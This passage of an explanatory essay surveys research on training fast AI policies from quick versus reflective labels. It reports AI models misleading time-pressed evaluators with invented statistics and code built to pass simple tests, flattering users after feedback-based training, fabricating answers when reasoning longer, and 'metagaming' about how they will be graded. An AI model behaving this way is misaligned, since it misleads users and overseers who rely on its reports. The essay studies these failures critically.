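Liang and colleagues argue that errors in simulated outcomes do less harm than a shopper's wrong expectations. A chatbot can raise a shopper's hopes by exaggerating, but exaggeration can't improve the simulated outcome because the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's description of the product.

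A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is also an immediate rating. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a chat model that answers without written reasoning. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and OpenAI withdrew it four days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback.

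OpenAI explained in a fuller account, which Willison (2025) quoted on May 2, that the update had added an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If the panicking user from the opening case is told that the presentation will be wonderful, the user clicks thumbs-up that evening, before giving the presentation.

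This was a snap label training a fast policy, at a company whose chatbot had 500 million weekly users, but it wasn't an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked good separately may have combined to cause the problem. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is similar to asking shoppers again after they have opened the box.

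### Convincing people who have three minutes

Haste also matters when people check a finished model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and belong to an earlier generation, so the exact rates they measured are mainly of historical interest.

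In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had 3 minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had 10 minutes to decide whether it worked. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that these evaluators accepted as correct.

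| Source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: judgments collected without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Passages: votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs: passing two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's summary are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs than before.

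After RLHF, the models were barely better at the tasks, but they were better at defending wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that seemed coherent. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Most evaluators made more errors when judging the models' outputs after RLHF, although they spent the same amount of time or slightly more.

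The 3- and 10-minute limits applied to the people who tested the models, not to those whose judgments trained them. Both limits were too short for reading an average passage at normal speed, since 5,000 or so tokens (perhaps 3,700 words) would take a quarter of an hour. Evaluators with 3 minutes had to accept much of the argument without checking it. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limits, so their results can't show how many of these mistakes more time would have prevented.

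The first two rows of the table come close to a comparison of slow and fast labels. A model trained on judgments given without a time limit misled evaluators about as much as one trained on the votes of website users, who may spend about a minute on an evaluation, according to Wen and colleagues. But the two sets of labels came from different people doing different tasks, and people without a deadline don't necessarily take long. Rewarding the model for being right instead of for winning approval did help. The model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers fooled people far less often.

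### Telling raters how to judge

Two raters with the same values and the same amount of time can still give opposite labels if they understand the question differently. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned the scoring, then compared short stretches of driving.

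Suppose one vehicle collects coins while heading away from the destination, and another drives straight towards it but hasn't arrived yet. The first has more points so far, but the second has made better decisions. Most RLHF methods assume that people compare the points so far, called the partial return, so the methods use partial returns as the values in the Bradley–Terry formula.

A rival assumption is that people compare regret, the number of points each vehicle gave up by not making the best possible moves. The formula stays the same, but lower regret counts as higher value. Working out regret takes more thought because the rater has to imagine what the vehicle could have done instead.

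Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering raters towards one assumption or the other. They displayed the relevant number beside each stretch, taught people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The first two clearly shifted people's choices in the intended direction, but rewording the question worked less reliably.

The researchers then learned a scoring rule from each set of labels and checked how well a vehicle would drive if it followed that rule. Showing raters either number generally improved the driving, and so did teaching them to use regret. Teaching them to add up the points so far didn't, even though those raters followed the assumed formula more closely than untrained ones. Labels that fit a developer's assumptions better can therefore still train a worse policy.

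When people learned a rating method in the delivery game and then rated a different game with a spaceship, only the simpler method carried over. Those who had learned to use regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect the training had tired them. Raters who are asked to reflect in a demanding way may not keep it up when the task changes.

### Raters who contradict themselves

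In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. They did not change the conditions of rating. In PRISM, a public collection of rated chatbot conversations, one person had scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help.

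In PRISM, the same person sometimes rated two near-identical items, and in 20% of 683 such pairs the scores were at least 15 points apart. The researchers examined 44 of these contradictions in which the prompt, reply and model were exactly the same. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them, as with "Hello". In another 14, they thought the rater had built a preference on the spot and could have built a different one. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers attributed four cases to misreading or confusion, and only one to a real opinion that was still forming.

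In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it with the same meaning but different wording. A person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

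Less consistent raters also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. But part of the link may be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing any group of raters would also flip some close verdicts, so the 18.6% should be compared with the result of removing the same number of raters at random.

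Ghafouri and colleagues mention time pressure as one cause of unreliable answers but didn't test it, and they leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. More time might help the person who misread a reply, but it's hard to see how it would help the one rating "Hello".

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 replies that 1,396 people had scored in PRISM. Length, formatting and the phrases chatbots use when they refuse a request were at least as closely linked to the scores as the researchers' text-based measures of qualities people had said they cared about, such as factual accuracy. Those measures were crude, and people who valued a quality did tend to prefer models that other participants considered strong on it. But a fast policy can control the length and layout of a reply without deliberation, whereas checking its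 facts takes work. If both earn similar rewards, the policy may learn mostly to adjust length and layout.

### Slow labels on fast policies

Most of these experiments test what happens when labels are hasty, uninformed or inconsistent. They show that changing the rating conditions can change the labels, and in several cases the model as well. A developer who has good reflective labels and a model that must answer immediately needs a different test, one that measures how much of the raters' reflective judgment the model reproduces.

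Evans and colleagues came closest to testing a fast policy trained on reflective labels. They trained a regression, which takes almost no time to run, to predict people's slowest answers, but those answers were too similar to the fast ones for the test to be very informative. Agan and colleagues trained one recommender on unhurried choices, but they measured how biased its rankings were, not how well they matched what viewers would choose on reflection.

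A direct test would have the same people label the same conversations twice, once in a few seconds and once after careful study. Researchers would train two copies of a fast model, one on each set of labels, and score both against slow judgments of new conversations. The informative cases would be those in which people had changed their minds. If the copy trained on slow labels did no better than the other on those cases, the extra rating time would not have helped that model, even if it had improved the labels.

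## AI models tested with and without time to reason

This test is cheaper to run when an AI model supplies the labels, because researchers can make the model answer at once or let it reason in writing first. They can do the same with the policy. These tests show how much written reasoning changes a model's judgments, and a few also show whether a model that answers at once can learn the judgments reached after reasoning.

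### Labels from a model that reasons first

Anthropic tried quick and slow labelling in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a model's. For each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke a harmful reply, a "feedback model" compared two replies using one of 16 written principles. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to score the policy in the usual way.

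The researchers took the quick labels from the probabilities that a feedback model gave to "A" and "B" as its next word. The slow labels came from a different feedback model, which wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Crowdworkers' comparisons suggested that the slow labels produced a slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful policy. Neither policy reasoned before replying, so the slow labels may have had some effect on a fast model, but the change of feedback model could also explain such a small difference.

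Reasoning made the labels overconfident. Without it, the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so when it gave an answer a 70% chance of being right, it was right about 70% of the time. After arguing for one reply, the model gave that reply a probability near 100%, and the labels no longer showed which choices were close. The researchers therefore limited every label produced after reasoning to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% trains the reward model to put the two scores about 4.6 apart, since ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, while a label of 60% trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

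Policies trained too much could also start adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. A policy trained on the worker's choice of the warmer reply could similarly learn to sound caring without learning who needs care.

### Reward models that reason

A conventional reward model scores a reply in one pass, while a generative reward model writes an assessment first. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model with 8 billion parameters to judge in both ways. It normally names the better of two replies as its first word, but adding the word "tie" to the prompt makes it reason before choosing.

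The table compares its two modes with Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model built on the same base model. The numbers are scores out of 100 on three standard tests.

| Test | Answering at once | After reasoning | Skywork, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (chat, safety and reasoning) | 87.5 | 91.9 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench (subtle differences in content) | 80.3 | 88.2 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench (complex tasks with right answers) | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
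| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 83.2 |

Reasoning raised the average score by 6.6 points. Without reasoning, Skywork scored within a point of the reasoning mode, but it was trained on about 20 million labels, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000. More labels can apparently replace much of the reasoning. They helped least on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices small errors of substance and ignores attractive style. Skywork closed less than a third of the gap between the two modes on that test.

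Training the model to reason hardly affected its immediate verdicts, which changed by no more than 0.7 points on any of the tests. A developer who wants a fast judge to benefit from reasoning has to train it on the results of that reasoning.

Reasoning helps more with some tasks than others. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that most of the best reward models for long texts are conventional ones, but most of these score only about 70% on mathematical reasoning, where generative models do better. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that generative models also perform better on data unlike their training data.

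A reward model runs during training, so it can take longer than the deployed policy can. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), for example, a judge reasons before scoring replies from 0 to 10, while the policy learns to replace its written reasoning with abstract tokens.

### Training slow answers into fast ones

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested whether a model could learn to immediately give the answers it had reached by a slower method. They had Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, answer many questions using the slower method. They kept the answers that came up consistently, discarded the intermediate steps, and trained the model to go straight from question to answer. They did not use correct answers written by people.

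In two of the tasks, the slow method was to rephrase the question and then answer it.

| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |

The trained model did far better than its slow teacher on the letter task, so the teacher's extra thinking cannot explain all of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also trained a copy on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, and it reached 69.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore did not require the slow method. Filtering mattered too, since training on unfiltered slow answers gave 87.5%. If the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, a majority vote produces better labels than the teacher's typical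 answer.

Some of the coin task's difficulty came from its wording. Adding "Flip means reverse" to the prompt and asking for a yes or no answer raised direct accuracy from 56.1% to 66.8%, a gain about half as large as the slow method's.

A third method, Branch-Solve-Merge, is closer to what a rater does. A model lists criteria for judging a reply, scores the reply on each criterion separately, and averages the scores. This takes five to six times as much computation as an ordinary verdict. Yu and colleagues applied it to 19,672 pairs of replies and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two replies. After training on these verdicts, the model needed only four tokens to give a verdict, and it agreed with human judges more often than the slow method did. It also improved on a test with different kinds of questions.

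They also distilled a method for avoiding flattery, in which the model first rewrites a question to remove the user's opinion and irrelevant details. The trained model resisted users' opinions about as well without the rewriting step.

Distillation failed on school mathematics. Yu and colleagues trained the model on 7,461 problems paired with answers it had reached through written reasoning, but it remained poor at answering directly. Only 56.8% of those training answers were right, which probably contributed. The problems also require intermediate results, which the model may not have been able to compute in a single pass. Where distillation succeeded, the method mainly changed which parts of a question the model paid attention to. Thinking of a more fragile reader, as the worker did before choosing the warmer reply, seems closer to this change in attention than to arithmetic, but nobody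 has tested it.

Later work suggests the result depends on the model. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that models trained to reason can solve hard problems with little more computation than a direct answer takes, and still do better than ordinary models. Ordinary models do badly when they have to rely on their own reasoning instead of imitating another model's. Yu and colleagues used an ordinary model, so the failure in mathematics may not apply to current models.

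### Teaching the policy to reason about rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) takes the opposite approach and has the policy itself deliberate. According to the announcement, safety training often fails because models have to respond instantly and have to guess the rules from labelled examples. In *Constitutional AI*, only the labels reach the policy, not the principles behind them.

OpenAI's method starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant safety rules in the prompt and collects the model's reasoning and answers. It then trains the model on these results with the rules removed from the prompt, which teaches the model to recall and apply them unaided. A reward model given the rules then scores further answers.

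As in the imitation gap, the source of the training examples has information that the trained model lacks. This does little harm here because the safety rules stay the same, so the model can memorise them, whereas the good door in the Poisoned Doors game changes every round.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an untraceable way to pay for something, writing in a simple letter-substitution code. OpenAI's o1 model decodes the message in its reasoning, recalls the rule against helping people evade the police, and refuses. The message contained everything the model needed, but the model had to decode it first. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. These models differ in much more than whether they reason, so the tests don't isolate the effect of reasoning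 on refusals.

OpenAI gives no figures for the delay. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on light reasoning settings and found that their averages ranged from 33 to 2,639 tokens of reasoning per moral question. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, that would take between a third of a second and 26 seconds. A voice assistant might have time for the shortest reasoning, but most callers would hang up after 26 seconds of silence.

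Some measures that add no reasoning time may help with refusals. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text placed before each conversation, improved the model's handling of harmful requests, but the headline results don't separate short reasoning from long. Switching reasoning off for a clean comparison is also becoming harder. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", without an "off" level.

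### Moral dilemmas with reasoning on and off

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave many language models 640 versions of a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Sometimes the models had to reason before deciding, and sometimes decide first and then explain. In dilemmas where the two groups differed in size, the researchers scored decisions from 0 (always saving the single person) to 1 (always saving the larger group). The average was 0.64 when the models decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first.

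That is a much larger shift than deliberation produces in people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas. The models' reasons don't match Greene's account, in which deliberation is mostly about counting lives. When models reasoned first, they appealed more to moral rules and less to consequences than when they explained a decision afterwards, yet they saved more people. They often cited the rule that all lives count equally, and models that relied on it more tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues suspect that models that decide first rely on associations from their training data, such as a preference for doctors over criminals, and then make up a justification.

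The researchers also compared six reasoning-trained models with similar ordinary models. In two of these comparisons, they turned on the built-in reasoning mode of a Qwen 3 model, and the scores rose from 0.92 to 0.94 and from 0.95 to 1.00. But the ordinary models had also written out their reasoning before deciding, so this part of the study compares two kinds of reasoning.

A prompt's wording can make reasoning appear to change a model's answers. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was decisively more utilitarian than GPT-4o. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the comparison with a reworded trolley dilemma, and GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time, like the reasoning models.

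Madur's study tests speed more closely because each model kept the same weights and only the reasoning setting changed. It used 100 scenarios, including trolley cases, harmless taboos and policy questions such as predictive policing. Each model answered three times in each setting, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per question | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
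|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably noise, since verdicts also differed among the three answers within one setting in up to 7 of 100 scenarios. Gemini's quick setting still allowed minimal reasoning, which may help explain why its verdicts hardly changed.

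The models disagreed on 21 scenarios when they answered immediately. With time to reason, the average number of agreeing pairs of models on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Some increase would be likely even if reasoning did nothing, because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement. The models had been unanimous on the other 79, so agreement there could only fall, and it fell on four. Across all 100 scenarios, the share of agreeing pairs rose only from about 90% to 91%.

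Madur also varied personal details such as nationality or age in ten scenarios, to see whether a model's verdict depended on them. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict depended on them in three scenarios without reasoning and in one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two scenarios to one with reasoning, and the other models stayed at one. No model became less consistent, but GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved by only one scenario.

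Current models usually give the same verdict on well-known dilemmas with or without time to reason. Their training data probably includes many discussions of trolley cases, so the result might be different for unfamiliar situations.

Reasoning may improve models' actions more than their verdicts. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what models judge to be right with what they do under pressure to act otherwise. Before acting, a model had 512 tokens either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation without evaluating it. Llama-3.1 broke the norm about 30% as often after reasoning as after restating. OLMo-3, which often ran out of tokens before finishing, broke it about 72% as often after reasoning as after restating.

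Both groups of answers followed the same amount of text, so extra computation alone can't explain the difference. In Philippsen and colleagues' experiment on punishment, people likewise behaved differently after the same pause depending on what they thought about. In OLMo-3, about a third of the effect came from naming the relevant norm. A developer could name the norm in a fast policy's prompt, adding almost no delay.

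### Flattery

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up their own answer when the prompt suggests another. They tested six models from 2023 to early 2025 on questions with right answers. In one version, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. The table shows how often models that had answered correctly without this hint switched to the professor's answer.

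| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning made five of the models harder to sway and Claude 3.5 Sonnet easier. All the models were more easily swayed on questions without a right answer, including 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. The panicking user's message is also a question without a right answer, so a tendency to please the user could affect both a quick reply and a reasoned one.

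Reasoning can disguise flattery when it fails to prevent it. Feng and colleagues found cases in which a model made up facts, miscalculated or left out one side of an argument to arrive at the suggested answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, looked for flattery in the written reasoning itself. It reports average rates across several kinds of pressure of up to 61%, for Mistral-Small-4, when the pressure came in a single message. Readers may trust an answer more when it comes with a long, orderly argument, even if the model started from the user's opinion.

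### Guessing and holding back

More reasoning can make models guess more. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 models factual questions without web access and varied how long the models reasoned. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini.

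Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined at the lowest setting. In one case, its reasoning began with a guess that a researcher had won an honour "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, and ended "fairly sure" of the wrong year. In the earlier two-case example, a wrong act scores −3 and deferring scores 0.2. With those scores, replacing 25 refusals in every 100 questions with wrong guesses would lower the average score by 0.8.

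Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It can only rework what is already in the prompt and the model's weights. In this case *z*, the information behind the right answer, is missing, so extra time doesn't help. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, made fewer errors with longer reasoning, but mostly because they declined more questions. Zhao and colleagues compared shorter with longer reasoning, and they note that some reasoning can still be better than none.

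Other tests found that reasoning had mixed effects. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning corrects some of a model's wrong answers but also changes some right answers to wrong ones. In *HalluWorld* (2026), reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what a description contained from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. A model can check its answers about a description against the text, but when it predicts what happens next, reasoning gives it more chances to invent plausible steps.

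In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models made things up more often than other models when asked about terms and entities that don't exist. They did better when asked whether the thing existed, and worse when the question assumed it did. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium reduced its errors, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain their higher rate. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that reasoning also helped Qwen3 models find invented facts in a text and made them less likely to answer "uncertain".

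The closest test of deferring comes from programming. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that chance could explain. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Apparently the agents lacked the information that doing nothing was acceptable, and longer reasoning didn't supply it. A voice assistant whose training data never showed that it may respond with a question could have the same problem, however much time it has to respond.

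### Written reasoning and human deliberation

The term "reasoning mode" can cover very different amounts of work, as the range from 33 to 2,639 tokens shows, and the text may not reveal how the model reached its answer. A model's reasoning mode therefore shouldn't be treated as equivalent to a rater's several minutes of thought. Developers train models to reason because reasoning leads to answers that score well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how the developers will grade or reward it. Human raters may also wonder what their employer wants, but a developer wouldn't want to train a policy on that part of their deliberation.

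In Samway and colleagues' study, the reasons models gave before deciding predicted their decisions better than the reasons they gave afterwards. A fast policy asked to explain a choice later may therefore give a good argument that had little to do with that choice.

These comparisons measure how extra text changes a model's output, not whether the longer answer is closer to what people would conclude on reflection. Madur, for instance, had no human verdicts to compare with the models' answers. A model that gives the same verdict with and without time to reason may have learned careful judgments thoroughly, or it may be making the same mistake both times.

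### Slow planners and quick controllers

Some systems keep slow reasoning but run it separately so that it doesn't delay quick decisions. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that a language model typically takes between 500 milliseconds and 5 seconds to make a decision by writing text. Specialised models that only choose among fixed options can take 10 to 70 milliseconds. At 200 updates a second, Figure's robot would set 100 to 1,000 movement targets in the time a language model takes to make one decision. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour would cover 8 to 78 metres in that time, compared with about a metre or less in the time a specialised model takes.

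The slow planner can therefore choose where a robot goes or how cautiously it moves, but the controller alone must react when a child runs into the robot's path. People's considered judgments could train either part. But Figure's balance layer learned from recorded human movement, and Waymo's onboard models learn from larger models, so those judgments can affect these fast parts only if they shaped the recordings or the larger models.

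Text systems often use a quick first answer to determine whether to reason at length. Wu and colleagues' reward model reasons only when its first verdict is uncertain, as measured by how close the probabilities of the two replies are and how much probability goes to words that aren't verdicts. It scored 84.3 on average, about the same as when it always reasoned, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on the harder JudgeBench. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes another reward model that generates five quick answers and reasons at length if they don't agree enough.

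Both methods miss confident mistakes. If the quick part is confident that the blunt reply is fine, it never triggers the slow reasoning that would have corrected the mistake. Training the quick part on slow verdicts for cases where its confident answer was wrong might help, but only if it can distinguish those cases from the ones it gets right.

### Changing both the labels and the deadline

None of the experiments described here varies both how long the labeller thinks and how long the policy has to think. *Constitutional AI* changed the labels, but its policy responded without reasoning. The tests of reasoning modes varied the policy's thinking time while using the same training labels.

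Varying both would take four policies, trained on quick or slow labels and tested with or without reasoning. Let *S*(label, policy) be how well a policy matches careful judgments of new cases. The benefit of slow labels that the deadline removes is

[*S*(slow, slow) − *S*(quick, slow)] − [*S*(slow, quick) − *S*(quick, quick)].

If slow labels added 6 points to a policy that reasons and 2 to one that answers at once, the deadline would have removed 4 of the 6 points. An experiment that changes only the labels can't measure this loss. *Constitutional AI* found that reasoning before labelling made little difference to a policy that answered directly. The quick and slow labels may have been nearly the same, or they may have differed in ways the policy had no time to use.

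## Which human judgment a fast policy should follow

That formula scores all four policies against careful judgments, which makes sense only if careful judgments are the right target. Not everyone accepts that they are. An assistant could instead respond as a sensible person would on the spot, or follow simple rules that people chose after long thought. Raters may also have no settled view for the assistant to follow.

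### Considered judgment

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin compares a startled driver with the programmers of a self-driving car. A driver who meets an animal on the road may swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge the driver for that alone, because a split-second reaction involves no forethought or malice. The programmers have no urgent deadline, so Lin holds them responsible for making better decisions than the driver.

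Programmers can also work through questions that a driver has no time for. Lin's list includes how closely a truck is following, whether the animal is heavy enough to injure the passengers, how many people are in the car and what lies beside the road. If the car's sensors don't show what is in the opposite lane, swerving into it may be the worst option. The programmers therefore have to think about what the car should do with poor information, as well as what would be best with complete information.

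Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, turns a similar idea into a decision procedure. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the overseer does this thinking during training, the trained agent can still act quickly. Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage this way than they would if the agent pursued a goal of its own. For example, an apathetic overseer who rates actions superficially would produce a half-hearted agent, not one that aggressively pursues the wrong goal. The drawback is that the agent misses good actions that the overseer can't recognise as good.

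Thinking for longer doesn't guarantee useful ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. Suppose the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has one of 0.01, so the agent crosses.

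Christiano suggests two remedies. The overseer can rate the action by what the agent could have known, or can rate a crossing that ends in collapse very low and penalize needless caution only slightly. If a collapse is rated −1,000 and an unnecessary detour 0.9, the expected rating is about −9 for crossing and about 0.9 for turning back.

The phrase "at length" also doesn't specify how long the overseer should think, whom the overseer may consult or what to think about. The experiments on moral norms and on punishment showed that people who reflect for the same time can reach different verdicts depending on what they consider. More thought may not produce agreement. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*, Lin contrasts driving with the board game Go, where everyone knows what winning is. A car's designers first have to decide whether they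 want to save as many lives as possible or avoid being responsible for a killing.

### Choices made in the same situation

Someone who deliberates at a desk may also miss what matters in the situation. For example, a rater who reads a transcript doesn't hear the caller's voice shake. Sütfeld and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that all our moral intuitions depend on context, so developers should base a system for a given context on decisions that people made in that context. For this reason, they put their participants in a virtual car instead of giving them a questionnaire.

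Extra time may also let people think about how their answer looks to others. Sütfeld and colleagues speculate that this is why only the drivers with four seconds seemed more willing to hit men than women.

Sütfeld and colleagues don't want cars to copy hasty human choices, though. They conclude from the inconsistent one-second choices that people are ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly, and that an algorithm can be much better under high time pressure. They therefore want to keep what drivers see and what is at stake, but remove most of the time pressure. These aims conflict somewhat, because they expect that pausing the virtual world while the driver thinks would break immersion and make the choices less realistic, so they used a four-second condition as a compromise.

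The driver's perspective is also only one of several from which a person could judge. Sütfeld and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which most people preferred a self-driving car that minimises deaths, at least when they were not the ones it would sacrifice. Pedestrians have a different perspective, and so does whoever has to choose one rule for a million cars, since a bias that does little harm in one driver can do a great deal when every car in a fleet shares it.

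People sometimes prefer intuition to deliberation. Yoel Inbar, Jeremy Cone and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2010 that people favour careful analysis when a choice seems to have an objectively right answer, and are more willing to trust intuition when it seems a matter of taste. Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo found in 2022 that people favour intuition when they want a choice to be authentic. By that standard, an unrehearsed word of comfort might be better than a calculated one. But these studies are about personal choices, and someone who trusts a gut feeling about a partner may still want a company to plan what its voice assistant tells people in distress.

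### Quick rules chosen slowly

The philosopher R. M. Hare's lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978) discusses situations in which a person seems to have two duties and can't fulfil both. Hare resolves these conflicts by separating two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people act on fairly simple principles that they learned long ago, such as keeping promises, and feel bad when they break one. At the critical level, with time and good information, they decide which principles to have and what to do when two of them conflict. Hare was a utilitarian, so he thought people at the critical level should choose the principles that would do the most good if generally accepted.

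In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagines an "archangel" who knows everything and reasons instantly, and who therefore needs no simple principles. He contrasts it with a "prole" who can't think critically at all and depends on principles supplied by others. Real people are somewhere in between. A fast policy is close to the prole, at least until its deadline passes, so its designers have to supply its principles, though they lack the archangel's knowledge and speed.

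Asking which judgment a fast policy should follow differs from asking raters for the best verdict in each case. Suppose a detailed rule always gives the right answer, but a policy that must act quickly misapplies it in 10% of cases. A simpler rule is wrong in 4% of cases, and the policy misapplies it in only 1%. The policy then makes about half as many mistakes with the simpler rule, even though careful raters would find fault only with that rule. The better choice depends on what the policy can compute in time, which raters can't discover by thinking harder about the cases.

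Hare's view also explains the advice that people shouldn't always stop to think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, it may be a mistake to reason even tacitly in a pressing emergency. The mistake is to spend time reasoning during the emergency. People can reason about emergencies beforehand without delaying their response, and a developer nearly always has time to do so.

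Critics have asked why anyone should keep to a simple rule when breaking it would clearly be better. Hare can reply that people in a hurry are bad at recognising such cases and tend to find exceptions that suit them. A fast policy has no personal interest in finding exceptions, but it may still classify ordinary cases as exceptions. The reply is weaker for cases that nobody imagined when the rule was written. A person can sometimes stop and think critically, but a policy with a one-second deadline can do so only if it recognises the case as unusual and calls a slower model.

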